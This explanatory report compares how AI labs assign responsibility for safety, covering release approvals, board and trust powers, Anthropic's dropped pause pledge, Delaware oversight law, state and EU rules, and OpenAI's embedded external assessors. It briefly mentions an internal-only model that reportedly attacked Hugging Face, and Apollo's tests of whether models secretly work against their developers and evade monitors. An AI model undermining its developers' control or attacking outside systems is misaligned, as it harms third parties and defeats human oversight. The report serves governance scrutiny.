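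Companies have so far mostly withheld their technical secrets from outside reviewers. Glaese wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Anthropic offered METR's staff access much like an employee's, but excluded model architectures because of the risk of leaks. That limit is understandable, but it prevents outsiders from checking one of the things that most worried OpenAI's own researchers.

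Kolter and Christiano, who sit on OpenAI's safety committee, both understand the research and could hear such a warning without any secret leaving the company. A written rule that any safety employee may brief them in full, without a manager's permission, would take almost no money or effort and would reduce the need to take the problem to a friend at another organisation.

It wouldn't replace outside experts, who know things the directors don't and have no stake in the company. To cover contact with these experts, the three asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with safety organisations. The rules could name the people each employee may talk to and the subjects that need clearance, and require a channel that keeps records. Korbak used both OpenAI's Slack and Signal to talk to Greenblatt. Disappearing messages protected their conversations if a phone was stolen, but also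 deleted a record that might have been Korbak's best defence.

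## How other AI companies assign responsibility for safety

OpenAI's rules let Altman delegate the final decision on a release to anyone he chooses. Anthropic's rules name two people, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", and don't provide for a stand-in. Dario Amodei could still spend most of his time with investors, but he would have to change the policy before a deputy could formally decide for him.

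### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, is its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists draft a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and the protections against them, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The report and the criticisms then go to Amodei and the officer, who "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. The officer also approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model, reviews major contracts, interprets the policy, and monitors whether safety work under it gets enough resources.

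On paper, Anthropic's officer has a stronger position than anyone below the chief executive at OpenAI, because the officer apparently has to approve a model, while OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises. But Anthropic's policy doesn't cover what happens if the officer and Amodei disagree, or who can appoint and dismiss the officer. If Amodei can replace an officer who refuses to approve a model, the veto is much weaker.

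The policy doesn't name the officer either. AI Productivity, a minor news site, reported that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the role in October 2024. According to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), Kaplan also guides the company's research and helps oversee model development. If he is still the officer, he has the same conflict of interest as Chen, because he approves models he is responsible for building.

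Kaplan also has a lot of money at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists him with about 242 million shares in September 2026, although the founders have pledged to give 80% of their stake to charity. He may be better placed than an ordinary employee to resist Amodei, because a co-founder is hard to dismiss and has one of the seven votes that control the founders' special share.

Security at Anthropic has its own head, Vitaly Gudanets, who joined from Netflix in 2025 as chief information security officer. The company's scaling policy gives him no separate say in whether a model is released.

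Anthropic disclosed that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. OpenAI hasn't published such a figure since it closed Superalignment. The 6% can't be compared with the 1% to 2% that former staff reported for Superalignment, because that was one team's share of all of OpenAI's computing power. Anthropic chose what to count as safety work, and one week may not be typical. Its share prospectus gives no figure for safety spending.

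Anthropic gives staff more ways to bypass a reluctant manager than the law requires. They can report a breach of the policy anonymously to the officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, staff must be able to send it to a director. The board gets quarterly updates on all such reports, and prompt notice of any that Anthropic confirms and considers a material safety risk. At least 200 employees receive each Risk Report without redactions, so many people inside the company could challenge a misleading public version. Until July, the policy entitled all staff with regular clearance to the full report. Anthropic said it narrowed access because some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely.

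### The trust that elects directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. It holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly. The trustees would have to elect directors willing to do so.

Even the trust's majority depends partly on the founders. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three of the seven directors. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders hold most of the shareholder votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. To outvote the founders' side,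 the trust would need the support of a director whom the founders had already accepted. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, so these details need some caution, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, confirms that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. She also chairs the board.

Thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which he considers a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor quoted by HeadTopics, also thinks the trust can only partly hold Anthropic to account on safety. The power to overrule the trust might prevent a repeat of Altman's sudden dismissal from OpenAI in 2023, but it would also slow down trustees who had a good reason to act.

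The trust has some influence over safety decisions. Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to brief the trust regularly, get an outside review of a Risk Report if the trust asks for one, and get the trust's approval for the reviewers. Without such a request, the policy requires an outside review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public report.

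The trustees and directors usually receive a Risk Report after Amodei and the officer have approved it. The trustees and directors must also approve it if Anthropic's case for proceeding relies heavily on the "marginal risk" argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't require directors to vote when the company relaxes its safeguards in response to a competitor.

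In October 2026, the members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, and the scaling policy gives the committee no role of its own. OpenAI's committee looks stronger on both counts, because it includes two AI researchers and can halt a release. One of those researchers, Christiano, was a member of Anthropic's trust in 2023, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

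### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first scaling policy, from September 2023, set "AI Safety Levels" with stricter safeguards for more capable models. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards aren't ready. The 2024 revision repeated the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

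Version 3.0 dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It puts adequate protection against the most serious risks in the second group and writes that it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations on its own.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- Tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't prove that the risk was high either.
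- Governments had acted slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than safety.
- Some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had concluded that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

The main argument is that if one careful developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses influence. Anthropic therefore promises to delay a model only in two situations, both involving models that could replace all its researchers at competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections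 are at least as good as theirs.

The second condition is demanding because it requires every competitor to be careful. If there were four competitors, each with an independent 70% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four had them would be only 24%. The most worrying situation is probably a close race in which at least one company is careless, and Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

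Critics mostly object that a safety promise is worth little if a company drops it when keeping it becomes expensive. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, complained of a "moving goalpost" and wanted Anthropic to restore its pledge. The index says Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

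In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* had already pointed out that Anthropic promised a detailed definition of its fourth safety level before reaching the third, then released a third-level model without one. Anthropic replied that it had replaced that part of the policy in October 2024. This shows that the policy was easy to amend long before version 3.0.

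*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues in Anthropic's favour that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make them too. Readers who thought the company had bound itself were therefore mistaken. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also allowed temporary measures when the full safeguards weren't ready. The old promise was thus softer than many people remember, though Anthropic had benefited from being known for it.

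The argument about competition is reasonable when a careless rival is close behind, because a pause might then only change which lab leads. But every lab can make the same argument about its rivals, and each has a financial reason to judge their safeguards harshly. Requiring the board and the trust to approve the argument is a sensible precaution, although the policy doesn't specify who decides whether a case relies on the argument heavily enough to need their approval.

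The more serious loss may be inside the company. Anthropic credits the old policy with forcing it to build better filters against requests for help with biological weapons, because staff had to treat the safeguards as a condition of launching. It hopes that a published Frontier Safety Roadmap will have the same effect, but the roadmap's goals are not binding. By April it had met two of them, one of which was to launch ambitious security research projects. Missing a public goal would embarrass the company but would not stop a launch, as an unmet launch condition would if the company kept its commitment. OpenAI's handling of Astra showed that even binding conditions have limits.

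The Risk Reports may partly make up for this. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic can use the reports to warn that the industry's overall risk is unacceptable, even if Anthropic itself decides to proceed. Such a warning would give governments and the public useful information, but it wouldn't make the model safer.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

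It is harder to find out who is responsible for safety at the other three companies. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework named three internal councils that might approve the response to a dangerous capability, but did not specify which one would decide. The company has since updated the framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and internal use. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which body could halt a deployment independently of executives, and recommended appointing an executive risk officer.

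Meta's February 2025 framework left the release decision to "a leadership team", which could approve a model, ask for more tests or require better safeguards. It didn't name anyone who would be accountable for the result. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so neither directors nor investors could easily overrule him.

At xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking dangerous test results to deployment decisions. Without one, the results don't oblige anyone to act, so it hardly matters which executive receives them. SpaceX's share listing in June 2026 also left power concentrated with Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

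In the table, "unconfirmed" means that the answer is not established. It doesn't mean that nobody has the job.

| Company | Safety | Security | Release decision | Board-level review | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mark Chen, through Mia Glaese | Reportedly Greg Brockman from March 2026; unclear since | Altman or someone he designates, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Safety and Security Committee | Altman or his designee; the committee; the board |
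| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer, last reported as Jared Kaplan | Vitaly Gudanets, as of November 2025 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust are informed, and must approve some Risk Reports; powers of the safety and risk committee unconfirmed | Chief executive; apparently the officer; the board |
| Google DeepMind | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Internal councils, as of February 2025 | Unconfirmed | Executives; no clearly independent body |
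| Meta | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | "A leadership team", as of February 2025 | Unconfirmed | Executives, ultimately Zuckerberg |
| xAI | No evidence of a meaningful safety team | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; no procedure links test results to deployment | Unconfirmed | Ultimately Musk |

OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most about their arrangements, so theirs are the two that can be criticised in detail. OpenAI has the board committee with the clearest power to stop a launch, and Anthropic has the executive most clearly responsible for approving one, but neither company combines the two.

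### Teams that closed or shrank elsewhere

Critics of OpenAI often compare it with other technology companies that closed their responsible AI teams. Most of those teams did different work from OpenAI's, but the companies reorganised them in similar ways to OpenAI.

Google's Ethical AI team studied bias and the social effects of AI. Its co-lead Timnit Gebru left in December 2020 after managers objected to a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models. Google called her departure a resignation, but she said the company had fired her. In February 2021, Google fired the other co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, alleging that she had moved confidential files out of the company. Google kept the team and put its responsible-AI work under Marian Croak, an engineering executive, who said in May 2021 that her wider group would grow to 200 researchers. The dispute was over what researchers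 could publish and who led them, which makes it more like Brundage's departure from OpenAI than the end of Superalignment.

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers anticipate harm. Platformer reported in March 2023 that the team had about 30 people at its peak in 2020, and that a reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of them to product groups and left about seven. Microsoft laid off the remaining staff five months later, as part of 10,000 job cuts across the company. In a recorded meeting about the reorganisation, an executive told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Microsoft replied that it still had an Office of Responsible AI and had increased the number of people doing responsible AI work in its product teams.

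The Microsoft case is the closest match to the concern about Chen's reorganisation, because Microsoft moved people closer to the product and then closed the central team. But Microsoft may be right that more people did the work afterwards, and one case can't show how often integration leads to cuts.

In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, which worked on problems such as bias in its systems. The Information reported that most of the team moved to the generative AI product group and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to work on responsible AI and that the change would help it develop that work further. OpenAI made much the same argument for integration in 2026. Meta doesn't appear to have published the team's size.

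Of the four cases, only xAI's clearly concerns a safety function rather than other ethics work. In January 2026 CNN reported that three people who had worked on safety there, including the head of product safety, had announced they were leaving the already small team. The following month, after two more co-founders had left, The Verge quoted a former employee who called safety "a dead org" at the company. Musk attributed the wider departures to a reorganisation to make xAI faster. The unnamed employee might have a grievance, but the Future of Life Institute's finding later that year is consistent with that account, though it may not be fully independent because the institute's evidence includes press reports.

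### What the ratings measure

The institute gives each company a grade in six areas, one of which is governance and accountability. These are the Summer 2026 grades for the five companies in the comparison:

| Company | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
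| xAI | F | D | F |

The governance grade depends on four indicators. One is whether the company's legal structure includes enforceable commitments to put safety above profit. The other three are how much of its whistleblowing policy is public, how good the policy is, and whether staff seem able to use it safely. The last indicator is useful in a case like Meta's, where the written policy is reasonable but the institute considers it undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement.

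The emphasis on whistleblowing may partly explain why OpenAI scores a full letter grade below Anthropic despite having the stronger board committee. The reviewers knew about OpenAI's old exit agreements and might reasonably doubt a company that had used them. The grade therefore doesn't reliably show who can stop a launch. "Risk governance", which includes clear responsibility for risks and independent oversight, is one of four indicators in a separate area, safety frameworks.

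Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence, though not all graded every area, and they could weigh the indicators as they liked. The institute averages their grades within each area, then averages the six areas for the overall result. If four experts graded governance and one lowered a company's grade by a full letter, the company's governance average would fall by 0.25 points, nearly the difference between a C and a C-. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed.

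The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but some of them are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur, for example, is president of Encode, which helped write the Not For Private Gain report criticising OpenAI. The grades are the judgements of people who mostly want stricter rules, rather than the results of an audit, though that doesn't make the grades wrong.

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the grades are based mainly on public documents and press reports, plus a survey that five of the nine companies completed. For the first time, xAI didn't return its survey. A company that has good controls but discloses little could therefore score worse than a more open company with weaker controls. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume official reports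 are true.

Its evidence also ends on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's July reorganisation and the attack on Hugging Face. The March handover was early enough to be included, but it changed neither OpenAI's legal structure nor its whistleblowing policy, so it may have had no effect on the governance grade. Security is even harder to grade from outside. The institute can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because companies rarely disclose it.

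## Legal duties and outside checks

Directors of a Delaware company can be personally liable if they make no real effort to learn about its most serious risks. OpenAI Group PBC and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so this duty of oversight applies to their boards. Since 2023 it has clearly applied to executives too. The standard is easy to meet, and shareholders who sue under it usually lose.

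### What directors must know

Lawyers call such a suit a Caremark claim, after *In re Caremark* (1996). Prosecutors had accused Caremark International, a health-care company, of paying doctors to refer patients to it, which federal law forbids when the government pays for the treatment. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Its shareholders then sued the directors for failing to notice the misconduct.

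Chancellor William Allen thought the claim so weak that he approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting important information to them. He would hold them liable only for a "sustained or systematic" failure to do so.

In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court adopted his reasoning and held that directors breach the duty if they make no attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Shareholders have to show bad faith in either case, so carelessness isn't enough.

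In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the same court let a claim of this kind go ahead. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, and in 2015 listeria in some of it killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had seen alarming test results that never reached the directors. Blue Bell replied that it followed food regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations generally. The court held that the directors themselves had to try to monitor a risk that was "mission critical" for the company.

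*In re Boeing* (2021) followed two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that employees had no channel for taking safety complaints to the directors. Managers sometimes mentioned safety to the board, but only when they chose to, and Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn did not accept that as a reporting system. She also found that the first crash was a warning, which the directors had allegedly treated as a public relations problem. Boeing's insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle.

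Both companies settled before trial, so no court ruled on whether these allegations were true. The judges assumed they were true when deciding whether the suits could proceed.

The Boeing case is the closest to a frontier lab because the company had many safety engineers but no dependable way for their information to reach the board. A lab could similarly employ hundreds of testers while its directors hear only what management chooses to tell them.

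### McDonald's and the duties of executives

*In re McDonald's* (2023) extended the duty of oversight to officers, the senior executives who run a company. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment there and had harassed employees himself. The court rejected his argument that only directors owed the duty.

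Vice Chancellor Travis Laster disagreed. He reasoned that officers must also gather information and pass serious warnings upward, because directors meet only a few times a year and depend on officers for what they know. How much an officer has to watch depends on the job. A head of human resources is mainly responsible for that area but can't ignore a glaring problem elsewhere. The chief executive's responsibility usually covers the whole company.

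A chief executive who puts a deputy in charge of safety therefore still has some duty to oversee it. The ruling doesn't settle how much, because the case concerned Fairhurst and the court mentioned chief executives only to explain how officers' duties differ. Delegating is plainly allowed, and a chief executive who chooses a competent deputy, asks for regular reports and follows up on bad ones has probably done what the law requires, even if the deputy makes a terrible mistake.

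The ruling suggests that OpenAI's March 2026 handover added to some executives' duties without removing Altman's. Chen became responsible for gathering information about safety as well as research, and for telling Altman or the board about serious warnings. The same would apply to Brockman and security while he supervised it. If a tester told Chen that a model was dangerous and Chen deliberately kept this from Altman, he might have breached his duty. But a manager who leaves a warning out of a briefing because they honestly think it is exaggerated has not acted in bad faith. Most testers' warnings that never reach a chief executive are probably left out for this reason.

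The McDonald's suit also shows that an important ruling can achieve little for the people who sued. About five weeks after the ruling, Laster dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the warnings. The case against Fairhurst also ended, because an impartial board normally decides whether the company should sue one of its officers.

### Why a suit over the handover would probably fail

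A shareholder suing OpenAI's directors over the handover would struggle with the first part of the test, which requires showing that the directors made no attempt to set up an oversight system. OpenAI's board has a safety committee that receives briefings, and Kolter testified that it had asked for delays. That is much more than Blue Bell had, even if the committee has too little staff and information.

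Delaware courts have dismissed suits over worse lapses in oversight. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed one against directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to get into its customers' networks. The full board had allegedly not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years before the attack. The judge found the committees' reporting to the board poor, but the board had assigned them the subject, and he saw no sign of bad faith.

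The second part of the test is a more serious threat. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI staff had taken security concerns to the board for years. A court could infer bad faith if the minutes show that directors heard specific warnings and knowingly did nothing, but probably wouldn't if they show that the directors asked questions and accepted a plausible answer.

Shareholders can usually bring such a claim only if at least half the directors are unable to decide impartially whether to sue, because the claim belongs to the company. Any damages also go to the company, and it can recover them only if it has suffered a loss. To find evidence, shareholders first ask for the company's records, but a 2025 change in Delaware law mostly limits them to formal board papers. They would rarely see emails like the ones in which two OpenAI employees complained about monitoring.

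Judges are also much more willing to allow Caremark claims when a company has broken the law than when it has taken a bad business risk. Until recently, a lab that released a poorly tested model might not have broken any law. New AI statutes are changing that, and could make Caremark claims easier to win even where the statutes' penalties are small.

### Who may sue a public benefit corporation

The directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose. Someone harmed by an AI model can't sue the directors for getting this balance wrong, because Delaware law allows only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares to bring such suits. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

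At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in autumn 2026, a 2% stake would be worth $25 billion. Only a few shareholders own that much, although smaller ones can combine their holdings. Once OpenAI lists its shares, a $2 million stake will be enough, as it already is at Anthropic. A listing therefore gives many more investors the right to complain that a lab has neglected its public purpose or hasn't made enough money.

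An ordinary Caremark claim requires no minimum shareholding, so anyone who owned a share at the time of the alleged oversight failure could try to bring one. Among shareholders, employees may be the most interested in suing. The OpenAI Foundation could act more directly by removing the directors of the business. People who own no shares have to rely on a regulator or on the attorneys general, who made their own agreements with OpenAI in 2025.

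### California requires a lab to keep its own promises

Besides protecting whistleblowers, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must explain how the company:

- sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and tests for them
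- decides whether its safeguards are good enough before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- protects its model weights
- uses outside evaluators
- puts "internal governance practices" in place to make sure that all this happens

The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

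SB 53 mainly requires a company to disclose its safety oversight arrangements, and leaves the company to decide whether they are good. A lab could write that its chief research officer approves the safety tests of models his own teams have built. This is a poor arrangement, but the lab would have described it truthfully and could follow it. If the lab had instead promised approval by an independent officer and then let the chief research officer decide, it would have broken the law. Promising stronger oversight therefore carries more legal risk, which gives a lab's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

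The duty still has some force because it lets California's attorney general enforce a company's own policy. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is about ten minutes of revenue for OpenAI at its November 2026 rate. The publicity and the possible use of a violation in other lawsuits therefore probably matter more than the fine.

OpenAI may not have had to update anything in March, because its Preparedness Framework already lets the chief executive designate someone else to make the final decision. Its executives can therefore divide their work in almost any way under the framework. If Amodei wanted a deputy to decide in his place, Anthropic would have to amend its policy and publish the change.

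### Europe's rule about who monitors risk

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes much closer to requiring companies to have good oversight arrangements. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories have to divide responsibility for "systemic risk", which includes biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. The code uses four roles, similar to the three lines of defence with a board on top:

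| Role | Who might fill it |
|---|---|
| Oversee how the company handles the risk | A board committee |
| Own the risk and manage it | An executive such as the head of research or product |
| Support and monitor that work | An executive such as a chief risk officer |
| Give the board assurance that the system works | Internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

A company is presumed to have divided responsibility properly if it fills these roles as the code describes and in a way that suits its risks. One condition is that the executive in the monitoring role cannot also run the core business that creates the risk, such as research or product development.

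None of the executives publicly known to supervise safety at OpenAI seems to meet that condition. Chen runs research, Glaese runs both research and safety, and Brockman runs products. Jain's job is more independent, but she reports to Glaese, and it isn't clear that she counts as top management. Chen could own the risk under the code, but somebody else would have to monitor how he manages it.

Moving safety under research makes the code's preferred arrangement harder to achieve, and regulators could reasonably ask who now does the monitoring. This doesn't establish that OpenAI has broken the code, because the presumption is one way to comply and a company can defend a different structure. OpenAI may also have told European regulators about an executive whose role isn't public.

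The code also requires signatories to give the people responsible the staff, money, information and computing power they need for their work. It sets no minimum, so a regulator would have to judge what is enough. Still, a safety team without the chips to run its tests could point to a written commitment.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% of expected 2026 revenue would be about $1 billion. The fines are for breaking the AI Act rather than the code, so a company that doesn't follow the code may try to show that it complied with the act in another way.

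### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that don't pose an imminent danger to life. The 72-hour rule helps the state respond to an accident sooner, but it doesn't require developers to have an independent safety team or a particular internal reporting line.

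Illinois's SB 315 adds audits starting in 2028, which could fix one weakness of disclosure laws. A published framework describes what a lab intends to do, but until someone checks the records, readers mostly have to trust that the lab followed it. An auditor could compare the framework with test logs, meeting notes and release dates.

The audits' usefulness will depend on the standard that auditors apply. A lab with a vague framework can pass an audit that checks only whether it followed that framework. To object that a lab's testers work for the person who needs the model, an auditor would have to judge whether the lab's governance was adequate. Few firms are ready to make that judgment, although the states and the companies have a little over a year to prepare.

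### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit, the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

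On paper it goes further than the state laws, because it covers how a company governs itself as well as what it publishes. OpenAI already has such a board committee, but a company without one would have to change more. The external auditor could be the more valuable part, if the auditor can examine how executives handled warnings and can publish unfavorable findings.

No one can sue to enforce the accord, and a company that ignored it would mainly risk embarrassment and a dispute with the White House. Consumer protection or securities law might apply if a company falsely told customers or investors that it was complying. The accord may already have had some practical effect. When OpenAI announced its embedded assessors in November, it wrote that they supported its commitments under the accord, ITPro reports.

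### Four groups inside OpenAI

OpenAI has given independent evaluators early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, outside evaluators tested areas including deception, hacking and the ability to work for long periods without help.

These tests examined the model more than the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a lab's procedures. An outsider who can only send questions to the model can't check, for example, whether the lab's monitors cover every use of it.

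On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", matching a pledge by Anthropic. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, and one of the principles was time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI named four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

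| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI approves in advance which staff it may freely interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | It can't publish results on models used only inside the company |
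| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The team has four claims to test: that training didn't reward models for undermining their developers' control, that strong tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt.

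METR can set its own priorities within the run it examines. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is meant to be broader, but METR and OpenAI had agreed on it only in principle. Goodfire will use its tools for analysing the inner workings of models to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. The work may still make models safer, but Goodfire is supposed to check OpenAI's researchers, who would also be its customers.

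Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually detailed terms. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts of earlier runs, and the safety cases. OpenAI pays for computing power and equipment but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff. OpenAI also approves the individuals who take part and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

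### What the assessors may publish

OpenAI can ask an assessor to remove confidential information from a report. Apollo's terms don't allow redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable, but OpenAI can remove the evidence behind a finding. Apollo may then explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions. Readers could therefore learn that Apollo found a serious problem but not have enough evidence to judge whether the finding was correct.

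Staff interviews have a further restriction. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only if it finds independent proof or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the assessment. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but an employee may know about a problem that nobody wrote down. Without other proof, publication would then depend on OpenAI confirming a criticism of itself.

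Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, so the public remains uninformed about the kind of model that attacked Hugging Face. But the board's Safety and Security Committee will get Transluce's full, unredacted findings. If there is a dispute over access, Transluce can take it to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, and can raise concerns with the committee directly if that doesn't settle it. This gives the directors a source of information that doesn't depend on Chen or Altman, which may be the pilot's most useful contribution to OpenAI's governance.

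### Is this employee-like access?

Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessments were very narrow and that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, quotes her as saying that interviews with employees "help you find your blind spots". Apollo's terms require it to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches the team but isn't on the approved list.

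Korbak, one of the three dismissed safety employees, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a related complaint that OpenAI has too much control over who does the assessing and what they see. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had, according to the article, six days on site in total, so four months is a large improvement. They had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents, whose work they found unreliable.

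OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Its caution is reasonable, since it had just suffered leaks and intrusions. A company's internal Slack contains trade secrets and employees' private remarks as well as discussion of safety problems.

But the lack of an industry standard doesn't explain why OpenAI fell short of its own chief executive's promise. METR had also publicly proposed in October that assessors should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying the same questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the proposal.

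Anthropic's agreement with METR is closer to what Altman promised. It gives METR broad access with an exception for model architectures, whereas OpenAI defines a task and grants the access it thinks the task needs. OpenAI's approach protects its secrets better, but it is worse at finding problems that nobody thought of when writing the terms, which is a large part of the reason for bringing in outsiders.

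The disagreement became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering only "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Nightingale's researchers predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

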